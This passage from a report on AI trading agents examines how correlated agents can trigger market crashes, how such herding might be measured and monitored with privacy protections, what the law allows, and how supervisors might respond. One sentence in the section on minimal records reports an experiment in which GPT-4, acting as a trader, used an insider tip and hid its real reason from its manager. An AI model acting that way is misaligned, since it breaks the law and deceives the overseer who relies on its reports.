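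Wang and Saxena then put agents that followed these decisions into a simulated market for one share worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Other traders bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above that, and orders moved the price more as it became more volatile. A fall of at least 5 percent within the hour counted as a crash.

| DeepSeek agents | Shares they hold | Runs in which the false report caused a crash |
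|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 2% |
| 150 | 45,000 | 30% |
| 200 | 60,000 | 92% |
| 300 | 90,000 | 100% |

The agents respond to the report in the same way whether there are 100 of them or 300, so a measure of how alike they are would barely change between the top and bottom rows. The rows differ in how much the agents sell relative to what the market can absorb. In the same market, selling 120,000 shares spread over ten minutes would lower the price by only 2.6 percent.

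The timing of decisions also mattered. When 400 agents decided every four minutes, the report caused a crash every time. When each agent had its own interval, between one and ten minutes, the crash rate fell to 13 percent. An indicator based on hourly totals would hardly distinguish the two cases.

Making the agents less alike reduced crashes, but perhaps only because they sold less. Wang and Saxena gave the agents five investor profiles, such as day trader and long-term saver. Sales fell from 100 to 67 percent of DeepSeek's answers, and 200 agents then caused a crash in only 4 percent of runs. But 67 percent of 200 is 134 agents, and judging by the table, so few sellers would rarely cause a crash anyway. With 400 agents, every run still crashed.

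Models that respond alike to news can respond differently to falling prices. When a large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2 percent, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 17.3 percent, because they tended to sell once they had lost money. Luna's agents didn't trade on price changes alone and had no effect on the fall. A supervisor who had tested both models only on headlines would have missed this difference.

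Correlated selling can do harm even when every agent is right that the share's value has fallen. When the true value fell by 8 percent and the news was accurate, 400 agents pushed the price 10 to 11 percent below the new value. The agents' owners ended up worse off than if they had kept their shares.

The thresholds apply to a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash reliably. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1 percent of the agent accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, although all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and act on the same model's decisions. The simulation also assumes that the other traders know the true value and never withdraw, which makes the simulated market safer than the real one was in August 2007.

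The results do not appear to depend on Wang and Saxena's shortcut of using recorded decisions. When they instead had Luna decide separately for each of 200 agents as prices changed, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same number as with the recorded decisions.

### How older warning indices have performed

Banks and stock markets have a much longer history than AI agents, so economists can test systemic-risk measures on real crises. *An Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Systemic Banking Crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) found that conventional models would have predicted many banking crises, mainly from rapid growth in credit and investment, sharp rises in asset prices and imbalances with other countries. Machine-learning models still needed improvement before anyone could rely on them. The useful signals reflected risks that build up slowly, which suggests that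 agents' borrowing and overlapping holdings deserve as much attention as their latest trades.

The market measures described earlier have a weaker record. In *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015) tested how well 19 measures predicted bad quarters for industrial production, using only earlier data for each forecast. The table shows how much some of the measures reduced forecasting error compared with using the historical record alone. A negative figure means the measure made forecasts worse.

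| Measure | US, from 1950 | UK, from 1990 | Continental Europe, from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption ratio | -3.1% | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| Delta CoVaR | -0.8% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Marginal expected shortfall | -0.5% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Volatility of large financial firms' shares | 3.2% | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| Weighted index of all 19 measures | 6.4% | 1.0% | 4.6% |

Many measures looked good when Giglio and colleagues fitted them to the whole period. In forecasts that used only earlier data, just two of the 19 worked in every region and period, and both measured the volatility of financial firms. To be useful, an indicator of agents' correlation would have to forecast better than volatility, which anyone can calculate from public prices.

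Combining measures worked well in the United States, but the gains for the UK and continental Europe in the table are not statistically significant. The results also depended on the method of combining them. Putting all the measures into one ordinary quantile regression made the American forecasts 58 percent worse than using the historical record, because the regression fitted chance patterns. The same could happen to an agent indicator with dozens of inputs fitted to only a few crashes.

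A second difficulty is that the measures disagree most in a crisis. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) calculated value at risk with six standard methods and divided the highest result by the lowest. For the S&P 500, the ratio averaged 1.76 from 1974 to 2012 but reached 9.5 during the 1987 crash and 6.7 during the 2008 recession. Delta CoVaR also followed a firm's own value at risk almost perfectly over time, so the more elaborate measure added little as a warning.

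Danielsson and colleagues found that volatility helped predict later disagreement between the methods, but disagreement did not help predict later volatility. A widening gap between two versions of an agent indicator may therefore result from trouble that has already started.

The absorption ratio is regarded as a warning largely because of what happened before crashes. *Predicting Financial Crises* (Advisor Perspectives, 2010) reports that a spike in the ratio nearly always came before a market drop, but that a drop did not always follow a high ratio. Mark Kritzman, one of the ratio's inventors, also says in *Systemic risk measurement an early warning for investors* that average returns are lower when systemic risk is high. Both claims can be true even if most spikes are not followed by a crash. For example, if ten crashes each followed a different spike but there were 100 spikes in total,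 90 of the spikes would be false alarms.

Some apparent false alarms may be correct warnings. Giglio and colleagues found that rises in systemic risk predicted large cuts in American interest rates. If such cuts prevent a downturn, a measure that correctly warned of it will look wrong.

### How often an alarm would be real

Because crises are rare, even a good alarm will mostly be false. Suppose that one day in 1,000 is a crisis day, and that an alarm detects 90 percent of crisis days and goes off on only 1 percent of other days. In 100,000 days:

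| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis days | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other days | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, about one in twelve. With 250 trading days a year, a crisis comes every four years, and the supervisor would face roughly ten false alarms for each one. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent.

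A larger share of alarms are false when the event is rarer. Danielsson and colleagues estimate that a typical developed country has a financial crisis once every 43 years. With the same error rates, if the alarm had to go off on the day such a crisis began, only about one in 120 alarms would be correct.

Overall accuracy is a misleading way to judge such an alarm. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* points out that accuracy gives too much credit for identifying calm periods. In the table, the alarm is right on 98.99 percent of days, but an alarm that never went off would be right on 99.9 percent.

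The alarm in the example still raises the chance of a crisis that day from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent. Requiring a second warning sign would raise that chance further. Suppose that market makers offer to trade much less than usual on 80 percent of crisis days and 5 percent of other days, and that on either kind of day this is equally likely whether or not the correlation alarm goes off. Requiring both signs would then catch 72 percent of crisis days, and about 59 percent of the combined alarms would be real. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a burst of volatility can set off both signs without a crisis.

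### What a fair trial would require

The supervisor should define harm before looking at the results. For a stock market, harm could be a fall in prices of at least 5 percent within an hour that mostly reverses by the next day. Requiring a reversal keeps the trial from counting a justified response to bad news as a crash. Other uses of agents need their own definitions. In banking, for example, harm could be withdrawals that exceed a bank's available cash.

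The indicator's formula and alarm level must be final before the test period begins. The trial should record when each input became available, since an indicator that uses the day's closing prices can't give warning that morning. Danielsson and colleagues recommend that risk measures come with confidence intervals, signal trouble in advance, and be shown to work on more than the 2008 crisis.

A second set of forecasts should cover the same days without using the correlation data. These forecasts could use market volatility, the agents' share of trading and the size of their combined orders. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) likewise compares forecasting methods on identical data. It also notes that earlier work had not tested whether sampling error alone could push an indicator across its alarm level.

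A simple price rule would be hard for a correlation indicator to beat. Wang and Saxena tested one that froze the agents' new orders after an unusually sharp one-minute price fall. With 400 agents, it reduced the average fall after the false report from 9.6 to 1.1 percent. It also froze trading in calm hours, 0.6 times an hour for DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times an hour for Gemini agents. A correlation indicator would be worth using if it gave earlier warning or fewer false alarms than a rule like this.

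The hardest requirement to meet is a large enough sample of crashes. Estimating a detection rate of 90 percent with a standard error of five percentage points takes 36 independent crashes. If a market crashes once every four years, it would take 144 years to collect that many from one market. Sudden falls in individual shares could provide a larger sample because they are much more common, but 50 shares falling in the same minute are closer to one independent event than to 50.

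Acting on an alarm would also make the indicator harder to test, because a prevented crash can look like a false alarm. Supervisors could calculate the indicator for a year without letting anyone act on it. If that seems too risky, they should at least record every action that follows an alarm, so that analysts can take those actions into account when judging whether the alarm was false.

Some of the work could start without waiting for real crashes. Researchers could calculate Kohli's index in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, where prices follow a different rule and the agents copy real models' decisions. They could introduce false reports at times unknown to whoever runs the indicator, along with accurate reports and harmless swaps between shares. An indicator that couldn't distinguish these cases in a simulation would be a poor candidate for a live trial, though one that could might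 still fail in a live market.

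## Getting the data without exposing firms and clients

Testing a correlation indicator fairly requires records of what agents at many firms did and when. No authority appears to collect such records, and the firms that hold them have good reasons to keep them private.

### What authorities collect now

In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members about how they monitor AI in finance. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on which firms used AI and for what, usually through questionnaires. Few collected anything on AI-related market correlations, and some of those only asked firms to rank herding against other risks. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often than that, although the worst losses of August 2007 took three days.

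The Board found that direct indicators, such as a measure of how AI models interact, were "not currently available". It suggested three kinds of proxy instead:

- how many institutions use each of the popular pre-trained models, and what features and training data those models have in common;
- statistical links between firms' adoption of AI and the volatility or correlation of asset prices;
- how much autonomy firms give AI in trading, lending and allocating investments.

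The first shows how much agents could act alike, but not whether they do. The second relies on prices, which don't show who traded. The third indicates whether a person would have time to step in. All three are practical because an authority could collect them without seeing any agent's actions, but it couldn't calculate a live rho from them.

Even counting models is difficult, because some firms describe a model they bought and then adapted as third-party, while others call it internally developed. Two banks running the same model could therefore report it differently.

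More recent work still relies on surveys. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports the results of a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), written for the European Central Bank, also draws on surveys. That research found that shared technology could expose institutions to common risks even when they used it for different tasks, according to *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026). Such surveys can show that firms depend on the same suppliers, but not what their agents did on a particular day.

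Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination across firms in a live market. They report that studies of trading agents most often kept the agent's stated reasoning and its time-stamped inputs, while outside records, such as a broker's, were among the rarest. Measuring correlation requires almost the opposite priorities, because rho depends on what agents did, not on how they explained it.

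### Who holds which part of the record

In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail collects orders, cancellations and trades in listed shares and options from every exchange and broker. It could support most of the herding measures, but it doesn't record which AI model was behind an order. Brokers have until 8 am on the next trading day to report, so the data could be used to check a live indicator but not to run one.

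The European Union comes closer to identifying the model behind a trade. Investment firms must report their trades to regulators by the end of the next working day. If an algorithm made the investment decision or handled the execution, the report includes a code for it. But each firm chooses its own codes, so regulators can't tell from them when two firms are running the same model. A regulator could fix this cheaply by requiring firms to list the model and version behind each code and to update the list after every change.

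Operators know the most about their own agents, including their instructions, their loss limits and the times an agent considered a trade but did not make it. Providers have the widest view because they receive requests from many operators, and they know which model version answered each request. However, a provider may never learn whether the operator's software placed the order the model proposed, reduced it or blocked it.

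Providers' records would also miss some of the most dangerous trades. An agent's loss limit can trigger a sale without a call to the model, and Kohli blames automatic rules of this kind for most of the market-wide selling in the simulation. If an operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the company that trained the model has no record of its use.

| Holder | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
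|---|---|---|
| Exchange or broker | Orders and trades, with their times and sizes | The model behind an order; decisions not to trade |
| Operator | Its own agents' versions, instructions, limits and actions | Other operators' agents |
| Provider | Requests from many operators, and the version that answered | What the operator did with the answer; sales triggered by the operator's own rules |

### The smallest useful record

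No single holder has everything, but the necessary record is short. Five fields are enough for most of the measures:

| Field | Invented example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:07.250, on a clock that all firms share | Placing the action in a window |
| Coded action | Sell, company X | Deciding whether two agents agreed |
| Size | $42,000 | Weighting the action and comparing the total with what the market can absorb |
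| Model and version | The provider's exact version label | Grouping agents that share a model |
| Operator | The firm's legal identification code | Grouping agents that share an owner |

For share trading, exchanges and brokers already record the first three fields, so operators would have to add only the last two, plus a note whenever an agent considered a trade and did nothing. The records would need little storage. A million agents each taking 100 actions a day, at 50 bytes per record, would produce 5 gigabytes a day, which fits on a memory stick.

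The record leaves out prompts, clients' names and the agent's reasoning, which is sensitive and can also be false. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader, used an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason for its trades from its manager. They also found that no supervisory text prescribes a record format for agents. The OpenTelemetry conventions give software engineers a common standard for logging agents' steps, but they lack financial details such as the intent behind an order.

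### Telling agents apart

A supervisor can use these five fields to count operators, but counting the agents each one runs requires an identifier for each agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers that would show other parties that they are dealing with an AI agent, and could also carry information about the system and who is responsible for it.

An agent's identifier needs to stay the same over time, or Sias's test couldn't distinguish an agent repeating its own trades from one following other agents. Operators also shouldn't be able to create as many identifiers as they like, because one agent that splits its orders among 100 identifiers would look like 100 agents that always agree. Weighting by volume, as described earlier, removes this distortion.

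Other uses of agents have no equivalent of an exchange's records. When an agent shops, the store sees the purchase, the bank sees the payment and the provider sees the request, but perhaps nobody sees all three. An agent that logs in with its owner's password may be indistinguishable from the owner. To detect the kind of agent-driven bank run that worries the Bank of England, banks would first have to record which withdrawals came from agents.

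Hiring is easier to study when one vendor serves many employers, as pymetrics did, because the vendor already holds comparable decisions. But no vendor can see what its competitors' systems decided. Ren and colleagues cite simulations of lending in which every agent passed its own fairness check while the agents together disadvantaged one group, so a regulator examining the lenders one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

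### How much firms need to share

A supervisor with full access to every firm's logs could answer the most questions, but a leak of that data would also do the most damage. The supervisor can learn a good deal from much less data.

| What firms share | What it allows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider's share of agents | A forecast of rho, when combined with tests of the models | What the agents actually did |
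| Totals for each time window | Live rho and the effective number; herding counts; average overlap of holdings | Clusters that nobody thought to total separately |
| Individual records under pseudonyms | The correlation of every pair; clusters; recalculation with new windows or categories | Most of the reasons why agents acted alike |
| Full logs, including prompts | Replays of decisions and tests of their causes | Links to firms that haven't shared their logs |

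Providers' market shares are the least intrusive data to collect, but they change too slowly to track correlation live. They are still worth collecting to judge how far a faulty update would spread.

Platform totals can also be used to calculate measures other than rho. The Lakonishok measure needs only the numbers of buyers and sellers of each asset, which platforms can add up. Sias's test needs the same counts for consecutive windows, plus a sum from each platform that shows how far its agents repeated their own trades. To measure excess correlation, the supervisor can publish a list of public facts, and each platform can subtract its agents' usual responses to those facts before calculating its totals.

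Totals even reveal how similar agents' holdings are on average. Each platform scales every agent's portfolio so that the squares of its holdings add up to 1, then adds the portfolios together asset by asset. If U_k is the total for asset k across all platforms,

sum of U_k^2 = N + N(N - 1) × average cosine

because each agent's scaled portfolio multiplied by itself gives 1, and multiplied by another agent's gives their cosine similarity. For the three agents in the earlier example, which held shares in a bank, an oil company and a retailer, the left side is 5.63. The average cosine is therefore (5.63 - 3) / 6, or about 0.44, which matches the average of the three pairs.

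These methods assume that each agent uses only one platform, so an agent that buys on one and sells on another would count as two. Firms also have to agree on the categories and windows in advance, since nobody can recode a total afterwards. Two large blocs that trade against each other can cancel out in the total unless the platforms report each model version separately. But if only one operator uses a version, that version's total reveals the operator's trading. To prevent this, the supervisor could require at least five operators behind every published total.

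Pseudonymous records remove most of these limits, but trades can still reveal which firm made them. If a pseudonymous trader sells 4 percent of a company on the day a well-known fund announces that it has sold 4 percent of that company, anyone with the data can identify the fund and then follow all its other trades.

It therefore makes sense to collect totals all the time and ask for individual records only after a warning. Operators could keep full logs and hand over those for the relevant hours if investigators needed to replay decisions, as they would for an event like the FEET rush.

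### Adding up figures without revealing them

Even a firm's totals are sensitive if it has to show them to the supervisor or to competitors. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of several firms' figures without revealing any one firm's.

Suppose platforms A, B and C run agents for 400, 350 and 250 clients. Each platform standardises its agents' orders for the past minute and adds them up, as described earlier. The results are -110 for A, -90 for B and -40 for C. The supervisor needs only the total, -240.

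1. Each pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number. A and B choose 700, A and C choose -250, and B and C choose 410.
2. In each pair, the first platform adds the number to its figure and the second subtracts it. A sends -110 + 700 - 250 = 340. B sends -90 - 700 + 410 = -380. C sends -40 + 250 - 410 = -200.
3. The supervisor adds the three messages and gets 340 - 380 - 200 = -240. Each random number enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel.

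Nobody can tell from A's message of 340 that its agents were selling. Real systems draw the random numbers from a range so wide that each message on its own reveals nothing. They also need a way to recover if a platform goes offline halfway through, because its random numbers would otherwise not cancel out.

The method gives much less protection with three platforms than with thirty, because A and B could pool their figures, subtract them from the total and learn that C's was -40. It also doesn't let the supervisor see whether a platform has sent a false figure. One remedy would be to check a random sample of minutes against exchange records later.

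### Hiding each client in the total

The exact total can still expose someone. If one client left platform B and nothing else changed, comparing the totals before and after would reveal that client's order. Differential privacy prevents this by adding calibrated noise, so that the published figure reveals almost nothing about any one client. In the same example:

1. Each platform limits every client's standardised order to between -3 and 3. An order of -8 counts as -3, so no client can move the total by more than 3. Suppose that the total is still -240.
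2. Each platform adds random noise with a standard deviation of 17.3 before sending its figure. The three amounts combine to give noise with a standard deviation of sqrt(3 × 17.3^2), or 30. If they happen to add up to 22, the supervisor receives -218, and nobody ever holds the exact total.
3. The supervisor squares the noisy totals, averages them over many windows and subtracts the variance of the noise, 30^2 = 900. If the average is 51,850, the corrected figure is 50,950, which gives an effective number of about 20, as in the earlier example.

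Because of the limit in the first step, the total will understate how much clients are selling in a panic, when many sell far more than usual. It would still reveal mass selling, since 1,000 clients all at the limit would produce a total of -3,000, compared with a typical swing of about 226. To measure the money involved, a supervisor would need a separate total in dollars.

The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon. Apart from a very small allowance for failure, no published result can be more than e^epsilon times as likely with a client's data as without it. That limit is about 1.6 times for an epsilon of 0.5 and about 55 times for an epsilon of 4.

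Each published figure weakens the protection, because someone can average out the noise. Under Kohli's formula, one total with a noise of 30 has an epsilon of about 0.4, but publishing 390 one-minute totals in a day raises it to more than 10, which is hardly any guarantee. Keeping epsilon at 0.5 for the whole day would require a noise of about 450.

Whether that matters depends on the number of clients. Kohli shows that noise with a standard deviation of sigma raises the relative error of the estimate to about

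sqrt(2 / T) × (1 + sigma^2 N_eff / N^2)

where T is the number of windows. With 1,000 clients, an effective number of 20 and a noise of 450, the error of an estimate based on the whole day rises from about 7 to 36 percent. With 100,000 clients, it stays at 7 percent. The noise needed to hide one client stays the same size, while the correlated swings grow with the population.

### What privacy cost in Kohli's tests

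Kohli tried this on totals from the simulated investment agents, treating each agent as standing for many real clients. The simulation released one noisy total a day for 1,260 days, about five years. At the strictest privacy setting, an epsilon of 0.5 for the whole period, the median error in the effective number was 0.2 percent with 100,000 clients and 0.002 percent with 10 million.

These figures compare the private estimate with the exact one from the same data, not with the true value. Even a perfect record of 1,260 independent days would leave a sampling error of about 4 percent, so the error added by privacy protection was trivial by comparison. Releasing a total every minute for five years would require noise about 20 times as large. With 100,000 clients, an effective number of 20 and the same limit of 3 on each order, this would increase the error by roughly half. With 10 million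 clients, the increase would still be negligible.

Acting on each day's total is harder than estimating an average. Kohli also tested a participation breaker, a rule that caps how much agents may trade in a day once their combined flow passes a threshold. The table shows how much the breaker reduced the tail loss when it used exact and noisy totals, and on how many extra days the noise triggered it.

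| Clients | Epsilon | Reduction in tail loss | Extra days triggered, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total | None | 41% | None |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 24% | 23.4 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 42% | -1.0 |
| 10 million | 0.5 | 41% | 0.0 |

With 10 million clients, the private breaker worked as well as the exact one at every privacy setting. With 100,000 clients and the strictest setting, it restricted trading more often, by almost a quarter of all days, and reduced losses by less. That population was large enough to estimate correlation almost perfectly, because averaging over 1,260 days removes most of the noise, but a breaker has to respond to a single day's noisy figure. A supervisor whose totals cover few clients could therefore publish a reliable monthly reading but shouldn't use the same data to halt trading automatically.

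The privacy protection in Kohli's analysis covers clients but not firms. In the earlier example, the noise must cover a shift of up to 3 in the total to hide one client, but up to 1,200 to hide everything platform A does. Noise that large would obscure the total, which typically swings by 226. The published total could therefore reveal a large platform's strategy even though each of its clients was well protected. The analysis also assumes that the secure aggregation works correctly, and it relies on the standard assumptions about collusion between the platforms and whoever adds up their figures.

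### What the law allows in December 2026

Supervisors have the clearest powers over the financial firms they already regulate. The UK's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as it stood in May 2024, let the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, demand information relevant to financial stability from the managers of many investment funds. The Authority could also question companies that supplied services to regulated firms, but only if it considered the service, or a failure to provide it, likely to pose "a serious threat" to stability. That wording could cover a model that works perfectly but makes thousands of agents sell at once. But a regulator may need the data to find out whether the threat is serious.

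The logs must also still exist. American brokers must keep their electronic records in a form that makes tampering detectable, but Ren and colleagues point out that these rules cover the firm's books, not an agent's internal record of prompts and memory. The US banking regulators' latest guidance on model risk, from April 2026, excludes agentic AI.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and firms to keep the logs for at least six months. Algorithmic trading is not on its list of high-risk uses, so these rules may not apply to trading agents. The list does include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, which makes the Act more useful for measuring correlated rejections than correlated trades. The European Commission can also demand information from providers of general-purpose models, but this power is meant for checking compliance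 with the Act and would be a weak basis for a live feed of trading data.

#### Rules for critical suppliers

Two newer regimes give financial supervisors power over technology companies. Both aim mainly to keep services running, so neither fits correlation well.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. The European supervisory authorities used those registers to choose which suppliers to oversee directly, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The registers could also show roughly how many firms depend on each AI provider, but not how much those firms' agents trade.

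The first list of critical technology providers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to the law firm TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that these companies face reporting duties and on-site inspections by a staff of about 30 supervisors. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a discussion in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers could also come under direct supervision. Supervisors would then have a way to request data from model providers, but the requests would still have to serve the Act's purpose of managing technology risk.

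The UK Treasury has designated nine critical third parties, naming four cloud companies in July 2026 and adding five suppliers in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None is a specialist developer of AI models, although the Treasury Committee had recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. BlackRock and Bloomberg are relevant because many investors rely on the same BlackRock software and the same Bloomberg data, and shared inputs can make agents act alike. But the oversight covers only specific systemic services at each designated company.

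The legal test also covers the wrong kind of event. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if "a failure in, or disruption to" its services could threaten the financial system. If a model answers every request on time but gives every operator the same bad advice, the supplier's services have arguably neither failed nor been disrupted. Regulators have broader powers once a supplier is designated, however. They can make rules for it and direct it to act in pursuit of any of their objectives, which for the Bank of England means financial stability, and they can demand information that they reasonably need for those functions. A monthly count of requests by model version would probably qualify, but a demand for a live feed of what customers' agents decided would be much easier to challenge.

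#### Confidentiality, competition and borders

A provider's contracts may forbid it to disclose customers' requests, and many business customers pay for services that keep no copy of them. A legal demand can override a contract but can't recover deleted data. Data protection law also restricts disclosure. In the EU, a pseudonymous record generally remains personal data for anyone who can link it back to a person, so removing names isn't enough to exempt trading records.

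Competition law makes it risky for firms to set up a system on their own. Rivals that exchange recent information about their trading could use it to coordinate, and even a published total can help them do so if there are only a few firms. It is safer for firms to report to the supervisor or an independent body, which then publishes slightly delayed figures combined across many firms. Secure aggregation makes this easier to defend, because no competitor receives another firm's figure.

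The largest obstacle may be geography, since the main model providers are American or Chinese. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the EU may have only limited control over American cloud providers, even where the list includes their European subsidiaries. British and European authorities signed a memorandum in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical providers (Mondaq, *EU/UK financial regulators collaborate on oversight of critical ICT third party providers*), but it doesn't give either side new powers over American providers.

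Regulated operators and brokers are the most practical source of data for now. A supervisor could ask them to add the model version to records they already keep and to report totals each minute, without needing any model provider's cooperation. This would miss agents that people run for themselves on lightly regulated platforms, such as many cryptocurrency exchanges, where the only available record may be the public blockchain.

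## What to do when the indicator rises

Suppose a supervisor receives totals every minute and sees the effective number of agents fall by half. The supervisor could call the operators, limit what agents may trade, or stop the whole market. A crash may develop if the response is too weak, but an overly strong response to a false alarm does harm and may start the selling that the supervisor hoped to prevent.

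### A ladder of responses

The table lists the steps from mildest to most drastic. The times are rough estimates because no supervisor appears to have used such a sequence on AI agents yet.

| Response | Who could order it | Time to take effect | Main cost | Cause it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask operators to explain | The supervisor | Hours | Staff time | Unknown |
| Warn operators privately | The supervisor | Minutes to hours | Whoever hears first may sell first | Similar holdings, templates or loss limits |
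| Slow or cap agents' trading | Operators, brokers or exchanges, under rules agreed in advance | Seconds, if automatic | Clients wait and may get worse prices | Agents reacting to one another's sales |
| Withdraw a faulty update | The provider | Minutes to hours | Users lose whatever the update fixed | A change in one model |
| Halt the market | The exchanges | Seconds | Nobody can buy or sell | Any, once sellers have overwhelmed buyers |

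When asking an operator for an explanation, the supervisor needs to know what the operator has changed, whether its agents have reached their loss limits, and how much more they could sell. The supervisor can also privately warn operators how many others hold the same positions, which they can't discover alone. In July 2007, such a warning might have led some funds to reduce their positions gradually. But the warning is also valuable inside information, so every affected operator should get it at the same time.

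A cap should apply only to net orders in the dangerous direction. Some agents will be buying while the rest sell, and stopping the buyers would remove them just when the market needs them, as happened when market makers withdrew on 8 August 2007. A complete stop could also catch an agent halfway through a hedge, after it has bought shares but before it has made the offsetting sale.

The cap on sales also has to be divided among operators. Allotting shares by each operator's holdings that morning would avoid the inflated orders that come from filling the same percentage of every order. If agents want to sell $25 million and the cap is $10 million, that rule fills 40 percent of each order. An operator that expects this will ask to sell two and a half times what it wants to. If every operator does so, the orders add up to $62.5 million, and the supervisor sees a rush to sell that is mostly false.

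A provider that runs its model on its own computers can switch all its customers back to the previous version, but operators that run an open-weight model themselves must each switch separately. In Britain a supervisor could probably only request a rollback, since the Treasury has not designated any specialist AI developer as a critical supplier. Going back to a version that worked last week is safer than rushing out a new fix. Breeden cites CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 software update as a case where patching itself disrupted firms.

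If a false report caused the selling, a prompt denial from the company concerned may do more than any limit on trading. If the report is true, the supervisor may only need to check that the market can absorb the sales. Limits can have very different effects outside trading. A bank could slow withdrawals by agents, but frightened depositors expect a limit on withdrawals, so imposing one could start a run when only a few thousand customers had been nervous.

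The choice also depends on how often alarms are real. A step is worth taking if the probability of a real crisis times the loss the step would prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose a crisis would cost $20 million, and either a cap or a halt would prevent it. A cap that costs $1 million is worth imposing if more than one alarm in 20 is real, while a halt that costs $15 million is worth imposing only if more than three in four are. If one alarm in 12 is real, as calculated earlier, the supervisor should cap trading but not halt it.

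### What reduced losses in Kohli's simulation

Kohli tested several remedies on the simulated investment agents by running each market with and without the remedy, using the same clients and price histories both times. The percentages are changes in the tail loss described earlier, so a 24 percent reduction would cut a 2 percent loss to about 1.5 percent.

| Remedy | Change in tail loss | Margin of error, in percentage points |
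|---|---|---|
| Spread each trade over 5 days | -24% | 6 |
| Spread each trade over 10 days | -36% | 10 |
| Vary the settings of agents' risk rules | -52% | 6 |
| Participation breaker, loosest version | -27% | 9 |
| Participation breaker, middle version | -35% | 4 |
| Participation breaker, tightest version | -59% | 8 |
| Five-day trades, varied settings and the middle breaker together | -63% | 4 |
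| Ten providers of equal size | No measurable change | 5 |
| Random noise in agents' views, largest amount | +12% | 4 |

The middle breaker trips when agents' combined orders exceed 20 percent of a normal day's volume, and then caps them at 10 percent. Used alone, it limited trading on 14.6 percent of days, or about 37 days a year. The tightest breaker limited trading on more than half of all days, which makes it a permanent restriction rather than an emergency measure. When Kohli combined the middle breaker with the other two remedies, it limited trading on only 0.7 percent of days, or about two a year.

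Measures that spread trades and vary agents' settings have to be in place before an alarm, because nobody can redesign the risk rules of thousands of agents during a crash. The circuit breaker is the only remedy in the table that a supervisor could hold in reserve.

The reason spreading trades works so well is less obvious. The simulated market absorbs only 5 percent of the outstanding orders each day, so when a sale is spread evenly over five days, about 90 percent of it is still weighing on the price at the end. By Kohli's square-root formula, that lowers the largest price effect by only about 5 percent, so most of the 24 percent must have another source. Spreading trades also cut the agents' turnover from about 1.0 to 0.6 times a year, which suggests that many sales never happened because the reason for them had passed before the agent finished. Fewer early sales would also have triggered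 fewer of the other agents' rules.

The best remedy depends on the rule that makes agents sell. When every agent cut its holdings as volatility rose, varying the settings reduced the tail loss by 65 percent and spreading trades over time reduced it by 19 percent. When every agent sold after a fixed loss, varying the settings made no clear difference, while spreading trades reduced the tail loss by 34 percent. According to Kohli, spreading trades helped more in the second case because slower selling reduces the losses that trigger further sales but can't change the market volatility that all the agents observe. The clients also had different portfolios, so their loss limits took effect at different times even when the settings were the same. If a vendor gave the same limit to customers with the same holdings, varying it would probably help more than it did here.

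#### Why more providers made no difference

Replacing one dominant provider with ten equal ones didn't reduce the tail loss because agents sold the whole market in response to risk rules, which they would follow whichever model they used. Their views mostly led them to swap one stock for another.

Having each agent add random noise to its own views failed for a related reason. The noise mostly cancels out across thousands of agents, but each agent still trades on its own noise. With the largest amount, agents turned over their portfolios more than 11 times a year, which cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3 percent a year. Smaller amounts had no clear effect on the tail loss but still cost clients money.

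Provider diversity did help when a single provider went wrong, because a five-day pessimistic error did much less damage if it affected a provider with few agents. When the same error reached every provider, which a false report on a shared feed could cause, the fall was about 1.2 percent however the agents were divided among them. Combining the three remedies almost halved that fall, to 0.64 percent.

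Kohli also says that diverse models help with crowding in individual shares, but the effect was small. Among agents that traded strongly on their views, provider diversity cut the price swings they caused between shares by 5 percent, plus or minus 3 percentage points.

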